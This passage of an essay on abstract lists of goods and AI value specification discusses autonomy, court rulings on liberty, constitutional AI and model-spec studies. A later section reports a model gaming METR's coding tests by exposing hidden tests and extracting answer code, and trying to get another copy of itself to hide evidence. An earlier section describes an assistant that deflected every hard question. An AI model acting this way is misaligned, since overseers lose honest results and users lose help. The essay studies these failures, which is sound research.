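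Inglehart and Oyserman (2004) disagree with Chirkov about culture. They argue that individualism and the priority people give to individual choice belong to the same dimension, and that both spread as countries grow richer and people worry less about survival. Their finding is about what people value and Chirkov's is about what does them good, so both could be right. Together they fit the application reply rather well. Cultures also don't divide simply into an independent West and a dependent East. Uskul (2023) compared eight Mediterranean communities with samples from East Asia, Britain and the United States, and found that the Mediterranean samples emphasized several forms of independence more than the others did.

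Chirkov's evidence, however, is about autonomy in the sense of acting willingly and fully endorsing what one does. He distinguishes this from autonomy as a moral ideal, which he is willing to regard as constructed by particular societies, citing Schneewind. The autonomy that seems to be universal is therefore the kind a Pakistani daughter can have when she gladly obeys her father.

### Three readings of autonomy

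Berlin says the word "freedom" can bear almost any interpretation, and he mentions more than two hundred recorded senses. "Autonomy" is nearly as flexible, which is a problem for anyone who counts choosing a spouse as an example of it. A narrow reading may not cover what is good about choosing, while a reading broad enough to cover it also covers many things that nobody would list as goods.

We can apply three readings of autonomy to the same three cases. On Chirkov's reading, a person is autonomous if she willingly endorses what she does. The other two readings come from Berlin. Non-interference means that other people don't stop one from doing what one could otherwise do. Self-mastery means that one's life and decisions depend on oneself and not on anybody else.

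The cases all concern a woman of twenty-two. In one she finds her own husband. In another she gladly accepts the man her parents propose. In the last she sells herself into slavery, as many poor people did in early modern Russia, and does it willingly because the money will feed her younger brothers.

| Reading of autonomy | She finds her own husband | She gladly accepts her parents' choice | She willingly sells herself into slavery |
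|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | autonomous | autonomous | autonomous when she makes the sale |
| Non-interference | autonomous | autonomous if she was free to look for herself | autonomous when she makes the sale, not afterwards |
| Self-mastery | autonomous | doubtful | not autonomous |

The endorsement reading has the best claim to be old and universal, but it gives her no reason to prefer finding a husband to accepting one, because she endorses both equally. It also allows the sale. Chirkov could answer that a desperate woman doesn't fully endorse what she is doing. That may be true of most such sales, but it is hard to believe that nobody has ever made one wholeheartedly. Berlin describes a further difficulty when he discusses people who protect themselves by giving up their wishes, as a man might end the pain of a wounded leg by having it cut off. Similarly, a girl who can't refuse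 the man her parents have chosen may train herself to want him, and then she endorses the marriage too.

Non-interference does better, because it depends on what she was free to do as well as on what she did. If her parents would have locked her in her room for meeting anybody else, she lacked this freedom even if she never wanted to use it. But this reading condemns only obstacles, so it explains only what her parents shouldn't do. It also seems to condemn a law against selling oneself into slavery, since that law is an obstacle too. Mill met this objection by arguing that a man who sells himself gives up the very liberty that was the reason for letting him decide, but that argument goes some way beyond leaving people alone.

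Self-mastery is the only one of the three that separates all the cases. She is more her own master when she finds a husband than when she accepts one, and a slave isn't her own master at all. But self-mastery excludes too much. A nun who vows obedience, a recruit who joins the army for twelve years, and a bride who promises to stay until death also give someone else control over large parts of their lives. A reading of self-mastery strict enough to rule out slavery may therefore rule out marriage too. We could sensibly add that a promise is acceptable if the person can leave or if the other side makes the same promise. But we would add this because we already know that marriage can be good and slavery can't, not because it follows from the idea of self-mastery.

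The reply is most persuasive when its defenders switch between two readings of autonomy without noticing. They read autonomy as endorsement to show that it is old, since the cross-cultural evidence supports that reading, and as self-mastery to show that it covers the choice of a spouse. Each step is reasonable separately, but together they don't show that an old good explains the new one, because the two steps are about different goods.

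A fair answer to the slavery case is that a short list can count autonomy as good without counting every autonomous choice as good on balance. There may be something good about the woman making her own decision, even though the result is terrible. Berlin insists that someone who gives up liberty for the sake of justice or love has still lost liberty, since "a sacrifice is not an increase in what is being sacrificed". So the woman gains money for her brothers and briefly exercises choice, but loses nearly all her freedom.

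This answer saves the broad reading from absurdity, but leaves it with less to say. If nearly every willing act contains some autonomy, then pointing out that choosing a husband contains some doesn't tell us why it came to matter so much. A racing tipster who predicts that the fastest horse will win is always right and never any help. To call the change a deeper grasp of autonomy, as Moody-Adams would, we need some way to tell that from a wider use of the word, and it has to be something other than the fact that we like where it ends up. (The latitude that lets a philosopher fit almost anything under a heading is also what lets an optimizer find hollow readings of it.)

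The dilemma is most serious for autonomy and freedom, the headings under which most recent goods seem to fall. It is less serious for a heading like "health," which nobody could stretch to cover the choice of a spouse.

### How judges have read "liberty"

American judges have had to face the same dilemma in public and write down their reasons. The Fourteenth Amendment, adopted in 1868, forbids the states to deprive anyone of liberty without due process of law. The Supreme Court has taken this to protect some liberties that the Constitution doesn't name, if they are deeply rooted in the country's history and tradition. So when somebody claims a new freedom, the judges have to decide whether it falls under an old one. Privacy from gossips and photographers developed mostly in tort law, but the choice of a spouse became a constitutional question.

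The argument about how generally to describe an old liberty is clearest in *Michael H. v. Gerald D.* (1989). Carole had a daughter while married to Gerald, but Michael was almost certainly the father. California law treated Gerald as the father, and Michael wanted legal recognition and a continuing relationship with the girl. Justice Brennan asked whether American tradition had protected parenthood, and thought it had. Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the main opinion, asked whether it had protected the natural father of a child born to another man's wife. He found no case that had given such a father parental rights, and Michael lost.

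In the opinion's sixth footnote, Scalia asked why Brennan had stopped at parenthood. Brennan could have gone on to "family relationships", "personal relationships" or even "emotional attachments in general", which would have let him protect nearly anything. Scalia's own rule was to use the most specific tradition that either protects or denies the right. If there were no tradition about fathers in Michael's position, judges would consult the traditions about natural fathers in general. He thought any vaguer method would let judges impose their own views and present them as society's. He also pointed out that Brennan and Justice O'Connor had both appealed to tradition and reached opposite results.

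Only Chief Justice Rehnquist agreed with Scalia's footnote. O'Connor, joined by Justice Kennedy, refused to "foreclose the unanticipated" by fixing a single method in advance. One of her examples was *Loving v. Virginia*, the 1967 case that struck down laws against interracial marriage. The most specific tradition in Virginia was the ban itself. The Court also relied on the guarantee of equal protection. Scalia's rule prevents stretching, but a freedom that past societies refused can almost never count as an old one under it, which is the narrow side of the dilemma.

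In *Levels of Generality in the Definition of Rights* (1990), the legal scholars Laurence Tribe and Michael Dorf replied to the footnote by arguing that no neutral scale runs from the general to the specific. Michael H. was an adulterous father, but he had also lived with his daughter for a time and wanted to go on seeing her. Adding either fact makes the description of him more specific, and whoever chooses which to add has largely decided the case. If Tribe and Dorf are right, Scalia's method relies on the judge's own sense of what matters, much as Brennan's does.

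The Court recognized a right to same-sex marriage in *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015). Kennedy wrote the opinion, and his first reason was that personal choice about marriage is inherent in individual autonomy. He noted that the judges in *Loving* had asked about the right to marry, not a right to interracial marriage. If only the people who had exercised a right in the past could claim it, he argued, old practices would justify themselves forever. This is the application reply, and Kennedy explains well why somebody might prefer it to Scalia's rule. Chief Justice Roberts objected in dissent that much of the reasoning would apply equally to marriages of three or more people.

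In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), which held that the Constitution gives no right to abortion, Justice Alito made a general version of this objection. He wrote that appeals to a broad right of autonomy "prove too much", because at that level of generality they could also license illicit drug use and prostitution. He identified the broad side of the dilemma, whether or not his conclusion about abortion was right. Defenders of the right had to explain how abortion differs from drug use and prostitution, and appealing to autonomy was not enough.

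The parallel with lists of goods fails in some respects, most importantly because judges are deciding what a legislature may forbid, and something can be very good without being beyond a legislature's reach. A court must also say yes or no, whereas a philosopher can say that drug use involves a little autonomy and a lot of harm, which weakens the objection in *Dobbs* when it is applied to goods. Scalia's chief worry was that unelected judges would overrule everybody else, but philosophers can read "autonomy" as broadly as they like without overruling anybody. They can also conclude that a tradition was wrong.

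Scalia's demand that anyone who rejects his rule state another criterion for choosing the level of generality also applies to defenders of a short list of goods. Skilled lawyers with the same text, the same history and strong incentives to argue carefully have reached opposite conclusions about what "liberty" already included, so it would be surprising if a philosopher could tell from a list of six words which goods it already included.

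### A fair test

The usual method is to take a good that everyone now accepts and look for a heading on the list that fits it, but even a useless list would do well at this. To find out whether a list explains anything, its author has to settle the list and the meanings of its terms in advance, then apply it to candidate goods without knowing which ones later won acceptance.

One could test this on historical cases. The candidates would be things that some group began to value for their own sake, half of which never caught on. In 1832, for example, a community of Saint-Simonians, followers of an early French socialist, wore waistcoats that fastened at the back, so that nobody could get dressed without a companion's help. They valued this daily dependence on one another, but almost nobody else did. Judges would read a plain description of each candidate, with names and dates removed, and say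 whether it is an application of something on the list. Suppose ten candidates caught on and ten did not. The figures below are invented.

| How the judges read the list | Successes they accept | Failures they accept |
|---|---|---|
| Very broadly | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Very narrowly | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Usefully | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The broad reading tells us nothing because it covers every failure as well as every success. Philosophers who discuss only privacy and marriage overlook the failures in the second column. The result in the last row would be impressive, because a judge who tossed a coin for each candidate would accept eight or more of the successes and two or fewer of the failures only about three times in a thousand.

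Another group of judges should sort the same candidates without the list. If they do equally well, the list probably added nothing, and the first group was using its ordinary sense of what people enjoy.

The test is imperfect because a good thing can fail to gain acceptance and a bad one can become fashionable. A defender of the list could therefore blame some of the errors on the public, which is reasonable for one or two candidates but not for most of them. A list might also fail the test and still include every good, if nobody could tell which goods follow from it. But then nobody could check the claim that privacy was on the list all along.

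The worst problem is finding judges who don't already know the outcome. Few people know about the waistcoats, but almost everybody knows that choosing one's own spouse came to be recognized as a good. For goods that famous, we would have to rely on what people wrote before the outcome was known. A defender of the reply could search for authors before 1700 who prized freedom or friendship and therefore concluded that sons and daughters should find their own spouses. Several independent examples would be much better evidence than any modern reconstruction.

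It would be easier to test a list of abstract goods on things that haven't won acceptance yet. Anyone with a list can write down today exactly what each term means, and which things that only a few people now prize should count as good under that meaning. Somebody else can compare those predictions with what people prize in fifty years.

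## Can a system that understands the words supply the intended meaning?

The main reply to the charge that abstract goods leave a powerful optimizer too much latitude is that the optimizer might understand the words as people do. People don't need a definition of love to see what is wrong with a marriage that a machine keeps going by rewriting the couple's messages. If the machine could see it too, it might work safely from a list containing only the word "love". This reply has become much more plausible since Yudkowsky wrote *Value is Fragile* in 2009, because developers now train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, including love letters, divorce petitions and advice columns, which gives a system much more to go on than one word.

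A system could know what people mean by "love" and do something else. It could also do exactly what people mean and still go wrong if those people have overlooked something, as most people in 1400 apparently did when they thought about marriage.

### Barnett's argument about GPT-4

Matthew Barnett defends a version of the reply in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He addresses it to Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about powerful AI. He recalls two of their stories. In one, a man wishes for his mother to get out of a burning building, and the genie throws her out instead of carrying her to safety. In the other, Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Barnett points out that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, generally does what people intend, not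 merely what they literally ask for.

He distinguishes three things that a system might do:

- It understands human values if it can work out what people would approve of. It might still lie about this or stay silent.
- It solves the problem of value identification if it openly tells us how good any outcome is, about as reliably as a person could.
- It cares about human values if it acts to promote them.

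Barnett claims progress on value identification because he thinks GPT-4 can distinguish good outcomes from bad ones "with fidelity approaching an average human". He thinks developers could soon use a similar model's judgments as the objective for another system. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. He concludes that the complexity of value shows only that machines must learn values, because programmers can't write them all out.

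This is a good answer to the simplest version of the worry. The machine in Yudkowsky's dialogue about worthwhile happiness doesn't sound much like a modern chatbot, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI has admitted that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to handle language so well so early. But Barnett relies on what people find when they talk to GPT-4, not on measurements, and most of those conversations are presumably about familiar choices.

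The usual objection is that knowing what somebody wants is different from being moved by it. A MIRI research agenda that Barnett quotes illustrates this with contraception. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't stop using contraceptives, because they understand the purpose but don't share it. A tax lawyer may likewise understand what the legislature was trying to achieve and use that knowledge to find loopholes. Barnett agrees that getting a system to care about what people want is a separate problem from getting it to understand. He replies that people at MIRI used to describe both problems as hard, and that understanding now looks easier.

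Even for value identification, human-level judgment may not be enough. Suppose a model understands love well enough to approve only one in a thousand hollow plans. If a marriage counsellor shows it ten plans, one of them hollow, there is a 0.1% chance that it approves the hollow one. If an optimizer generates a million plans, 100,000 of them hollow, the model will approve about a hundred hollow plans. If the optimizer then carries out whichever approved plan would satisfy the couple most, it may well choose one of those hundred, since hollow plans can put everything into satisfaction, as in the twelve-unit example. This assumes that the model's mistakes are random, and a system that deliberately looked for mistakes would find more.

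Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to demand better-than-human judgment, and says that Yudkowsky's stories required only the judgments an ordinary person would make. He may be right about the stories. But the more options a system searches, the better its judgment has to be, and people have never had to evaluate a million plans for one marriage.

### One general principle against many specific ones

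The best-known experiment on how much meaning a model can supply for itself comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, used a method in which written principles, called a constitution, replace much of the human feedback in training. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes questions, such as what an AI would do to protect something essential to its survival.
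2. Another model writes two answers to each question.
3. A third model reads a principle from the constitution and picks the answer that fits it better.
4. The researchers use these choices to train a preference model, which gives any answer a score.
5. They train an assistant to give answers that score highly.

Kundu and colleagues wrote two constitutions. The specific one had four principles for each of five traits they wanted to discourage: stated desires for power, for self-preservation, and for self-replication, a taste for risk, and insistence on having an identity of one's own. The general one was roughly "do what's best for humanity". In one comparison, they kept the questions and answers the same and changed only the constitution.

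The researchers then checked how often each preference model favoured harmless answers over risky ones. The general constitution did nearly as well as the specific one on some traits. It did worst on insistence on identity, where it favoured the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A version trained on 97,706 more varied questions also did well on ordinary harmfulness, beating a model trained on human judgments at predicting which of two answers people would find more harmless.

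The general constitution worked only in the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), and not in the model with 52 billion. This supports the reply, since more capable models apparently need less explanation. The weak result on identity also makes sense. Most people can see why an AI that wants power might be bad for humanity, but it is less obvious why an AI that claims a right to define itself might be. The specific constitution supplied that connection. Similarly, a reader who knows what love is may still need an explanation of what it has to do with finding one's own husband.

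The general constitution was less abstract than its summary suggests, because several of its nine principles mention threats, risks or harm to humanity. The entries "love" and "autonomy" on a philosopher's list include no such hints.

One of the assistants, trained on the general constitution alone, also found something close to a hollow reading. It was reasonably competent at first but became evasive with further training. It typically answered the question about survival by saying it wasn't designed to give advice on complex matters and recommending human experts. An assistant that avoids every hard question poses little threat to humanity, and this one was the safest the researchers had trained by one of their measures of harmfulness, but they wanted one that people could use. They avoided the problem in another assistant by adding human judgments about helpfulness to its training, so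 in this case a longer list of goods did remove a hollow reading.

Kundu and colleagues call it "a potentially huge problem" that a general principle leaves its interpretation to the AI. They expect the interpretation to depend on culture, language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a comparison of AI training with legal interpretation, adds that such a bias is hard to discover before a developer releases the model. The dependence on era is the main difficulty for newly recognized goods. A model that had learned only from books written before 1700 would have understood the words in those books, but it would also have shared their authors' blind spots, and would probably have judged that fathers who choose their sons-in-law are doing what is best for humanity.

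The experiment is old, and models have improved a great deal since. It also tested models' stated preferences, not their behavior. Its design is still useful because few later studies change only the constitution.

### How models interpret vague clauses

Developers now train models on long documents that set out how the models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) examined OpenAI's Model Spec. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models express in ordinary use, and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user who meets the board in thirty minutes wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve the company's IT costs.

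Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and another model rated how strongly each answer favoured each value. Out of about 300,000 requests, more than 70,000 produced substantially different behaviour across most of the models. OpenAI's five models also disagreed with one another on many requests, even though OpenAI trains them on the same document, so the differences might not be only because the companies want different things.

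Zhang and colleagues asked three models from different companies to judge, by majority vote, whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. The judges accepted all five answers to 76.1% of a random sample of requests, but to only 17.9% of a sample drawn from requests on which the five models disagreed strongly. They rejected all five answers to 1.1% of the random requests and 5.1% of the high-disagreement ones. The researchers see these shared failures as a sign that the Model Spec contradicts itself or is unclear, since five different approaches should include at least one that it allows.

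The judges often disagreed too. On average, two of them gave the same verdict on about 72% of answers, while judges who gave verdicts at random but found fault as often as these three did would agree on about 52%. The judges therefore achieved about 20 of the 48 percentage points available above chance, for an agreement score of 0.42, where 1 is perfect. The researchers found that most disagreements came from different interpretations, not carelessness.

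Some of the judges' disagreements concern goods that philosophers list, such as knowledge and autonomy. One parent asked for a science curriculum that would keep evolution and climate change away from her children but still prepare them for college. One judge accepted an answer that left the two subjects out, because everything in it was correct. Another thought that leaving them out on purpose sacrificed accuracy. In another case, a user asked for his great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis, so that his friends would relate to it. The assistant declined, and the judges disagreed about whether it had protected the user's real interests or wrongly overruled him about his own family's story. All the judges knew what autonomy and knowledge are, but they didn't agree on how much each should count in these cases.

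Answers of very different quality could also comply with the document. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some also suggested legal ways to stay safe while others simply refused, and the judges found all of them compliant.

These figures should be read with caution. The requests were meant to be hard, so they don't show how often ordinary users run into unclear rules. The judges were models, and people might have agreed more or less often. One judge, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, found fault with 48.1% of answers, against about 36% for each of the others, and three of the five researchers were at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme. Developers have since replaced all the models. Some of the conflicts may have no right answer, in which case better wording wouldn't help.

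*Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that when the wording doesn't decide a case, the people who rate answers and the training process have considerable discretion over which answers win. A general clause in such a document has many possible specifications, in Richardson's sense, and training settles on one of them, possibly without anyone having chosen it.

### Rules and judgment in the laboratories' own documents

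The companies know about this problem and combine two approaches. Some of OpenAI's clauses are close to rules, like the one on avoiding regulated advice, while others call for judgment. Under "Respect the letter and spirit of instructions", OpenAI compares a good assistant to a conscientious employee who may politely object to a request that would harm the person making it. Such an employee doesn't need every word defined. If her boss says "do whatever it takes to keep this client", she knows this doesn't include blackmail.

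OpenAI also uses worked examples to show what a clause means without defining it. One tells the model to write a business plan for a tobacco company without moral comment. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think the tobacco example shows that the models should have written the essay. But the cases arguably differ, since a tobacco company can have an honest business plan and the claim about vaccines is false. Someone still has to interpret an example by deciding which new cases resemble it.

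Anthropic has moved further towards relying on judgment. Its early constitution was a list of short principles. In January 2026 it published a much longer one for Claude, which explains the reasons behind its guidance. Anthropic said that it generally prefers cultivating judgment to imposing strict rules. It grants that rules are more predictable and harder to argue a model out of, and it keeps a few absolute prohibitions for the most dangerous requests, such as help with biological weapons. But it worries that if a model learns to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't help the person, it may also learn to put protecting itself before caring for people.

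That is a worry about a hollow reading of "care", and it gives some support to short lists of abstract goods. Two leading companies have found that they can't write down everything they want, and both rely on the reader to understand general words. But they don't rely on understanding alone. Anthropic uses fixed rules for at least a few disasters.

### Passing the test without doing the task

A model can also fail to do what people want when the instructions are fairly clear. METR, an organization that tests the abilities of AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often found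 ways to score well without solving the problem as the task required. In one task, it submitted intermediate versions containing hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to mark the final version. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

METR's estimate depends almost entirely on what one does with these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
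|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR trusts |

The largest figure is about twenty-four times the smallest. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement, and it usually counts cheating as failure. (OpenAI had the right to approve METR's report, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.) Still, the figures show that a capable system's results can differ greatly depending on whether we count what the marking program accepts or what the people who set the task wanted.

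This bears only indirectly on goods like love and autonomy. A coding task has a definite purpose, and an examiner can usually tell whether the model solved the problem or bypassed it, but there is no comparable test for whether a marriage is good. METR thinks the wording of its instructions may affect how often models cheat, so a clearer prompt might have narrowed the gap. The pressure to pass tests is presumably stronger in programming than in conversation, because developers train models on programming problems that a computer can mark.

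In one respect this result is worse for the reply than a misunderstanding would be, because GPT-5.6 Sol probably didn't think that METR wanted it to steal the answers. METR reports that the model reasoned about the evaluation it was in. OpenAI disclosed incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour, which it would have little reason to do unless somebody might object. So the model, like the tax lawyer and unlike the magic broom, seems to have understood the intended meaning and disregarded it.

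METR is somewhat reassured that the model cheated so openly, since more dangerous tendencies would probably also have been noticeable. But if later models appear to cheat much less, METR will wonder whether they have only become better at hiding it. Tests of whether a model understands love have the same limitation. A model that rejects every hollow reading in the test may have good values, or it may recognize that it is being tested.

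### Adding privacy to the list

If a capable reader isn't a complete solution, a longer list of principles won't necessarily help. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write constitutions, used a statistical method to reduce 185 principles to the 14 most informative, and 58 of Anthropic's principles to 15 for training a model. None of the principles in either short set is named after privacy, though one of the 14 is named after autonomy. The choice of 15 relied on 300 conversations about avoiding harm, so a principle that seldom made a difference in those conversations could easily look dispensable.

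Suppose a designer adds privacy to a list of goods that already has autonomy, relationships and pleasure. The longer list excludes a plan in which a household assistant records everything a woman does at home, works out what she needs before she asks, and never tells anybody, including her. The plan gives her more free time, more options and better evenings with her friends, so the shorter list may contain no reason against the recording.

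The new item does not rule out the other hollow readings. It still allows a machine to rewrite the couple's messages, and an upbringing that teaches the girl to want only one of the forty careers on offer. It also has hollow readings of its own. An optimizer could give people privacy by keeping them apart. Or it could stop every human from seeing the woman's records while it continues to read them all, on the grounds that nobody is watching her. The word "privacy" doesn't settle whether a machine counts as an observer, because for most of the word's history only people could observe.

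Anthropic's 2026 constitution includes both individual privacy and people's autonomy among the values that Claude should weigh. This is sensible even if privacy is wholly reducible to autonomy. Listing the same good twice would be a mistake in a philosopher's count of goods, but in a design document it gives the reader another clue to what is meant. The designer should then avoid simply adding up a score for each item.

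### An open clause for goods nobody has recognized

A designer could instead add a clause such as "and any other goods that people have not yet recognized". This answers the omission objection, because no good can then fall outside the list. But if the system had to decide for itself what the unrecognized goods are, the list would be useless as a guide. An optimizer could decide that perfect calm is one of them and sedate everybody. The clause would not rule this out, and the system could treat any objection as a sign that people had not yet recognized the good.

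The clause is much better as a restraint. On this reading, the system avoids changes that would stop people from discovering unknown goods, rather than promoting those goods itself. That would exclude replaying the most pleasant minute for ever, since nobody in that world could find out that anything was missing. It would also count against rewriting a couple's messages, because neither could notice the loss and complain. Privacy and choosing a partner both became widely prized because people could compare different ways of living and argue about them, and this version of the clause protects the conditions for doing so.

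The clause's weakness is that almost every action closes off some possibility. A new railway may destroy a way of life in which people would eventually have found a new good, and so may the decision not to build it. A system that applied the clause strictly might do nothing, like the assistant that sent every hard question to an expert. The designer would have to say which possibilities matter most, which requires some idea of what is good. Nobody seems to have tested a clause like this in training, so it isn't clear how models would interpret it.

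### Thick models of value

A more ambitious proposal is to change the form of the entries instead of their number. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) criticizes two common ways of telling machines what people value. One is to record preferences, which can't distinguish a value from an addiction, since someone who scrolls through his phone until three in the morning appears to prefer it. The other is to write values as plain text, as in a constitution. If an assistant knows only that it should "be helpful" and a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, it could reasonably give the answers, refuse, or explain only the ideas. Edelman and colleagues think asking the student what he wants only postpones the problem, because the assistant still has no standard for telling a value from a passing wish.

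They recommend "thick models of value", which impose some structure on what can count as a value without deciding which values people should have. They describe four ways to do this:

- A model can require that a value be part of living well and not merely a means to something else. This excludes "acquiring wealth".
- It can require that the value come from real practices or from moral situations that people have faced.
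- It can check whether the value holds up across many people and situations, as honesty does.
- It can accept a value if it improves on an earlier one, for example by correcting an omission. Respect for one's listener may improve on both honesty and tact, because it explains when each should come first.

In one of their examples, a user tells an assistant that she is interested in healthy living. An ordinary optimizer might try to improve her blood test results. An assistant with a thick model would find out what she cares about in health, which may be vitality and enjoying exercise. This is a good answer to hollow readings that replace a good with something easier to measure. If the model records that spouses pay attention to whether they really know each other, time together and reported satisfaction can't replace love.

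The most developed version is moral graph elicitation, which some of the same researchers had already tested. A language model interviews people about a difficult choice, such as how a chatbot should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to. A participant might begin by quoting the Bible and end up caring about whether the girl can consult people with more life experience. Participants then compare pairs of these considerations and judge whether someone who moved from one to the other would have become wiser. Their judgments form a graph, and the method selects the considerations that rank wisest in it.

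A method like this could find a good that nobody had listed. Suppose participants discuss how an assistant should help the parents of a fifteen-year-old. Some pay attention to whether the parents know where she is, others to whether she would ring them if she were in trouble, and a few to whether parts of her life go unchecked. If most participants come to think the last consideration is the wisest, privacy enters the model although it wasn't on the list. This wouldn't show whether privacy is a new good or a deeper understanding of autonomy.

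In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won. This is impressive for a subject as divisive as abortion, but it shows that people found the process fair, not that the winning values were right. A panel of fathers in 1400 might also have found the process fair, and concluded that a wise father chooses his daughter's husband. The method also didn't include using the winning values to choose a chatbot's answers. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

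The method also relies on a language model to conduct the interviews, so it needs the kind of understanding that its designers don't trust a model to apply to a constitution. If the model misunderstands people, the graph will contain its mistakes. But people can inspect the graph. Somebody who sees "good blood tests" recorded under health can correct the entry, whereas the equivalent mistake is very hard to find inside a model trained on the word "health".

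The table shows how each change to the list would affect four hollow readings. The judgments are rough and assume that the system acts on its list.

| Hollow reading | Privacy as its own item | Open clause, as a restraint | Thick model of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A home that secretly records everything | removes it, if machines count as observers | may remove it, since she can't object | removes it, if participants think of it |
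| A marriage kept going by rewritten messages | leaves it | removes it, since neither spouse could notice | removes it |
| The most pleasant minute, repeated for ever | leaves it | removes it | removes it |
| A girl raised to want one career out of forty | leaves it | may remove it | removes it only if the model can tell teaching from manipulation |

The girl is the hardest case, because she will sincerely endorse her career whenever asked. Edelman and colleagues want models to distinguish values that people adopt after reflection from values that others have pressed on them, and they list how to tell moral help from subtle manipulation as an open question. Every parent influences what a child comes to want, so a rule against influence would forbid ordinary upbringing. An assistant that talks to a child every day for ten years would raise the same question, and it could shape her values whether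 or not its designers intended it to.
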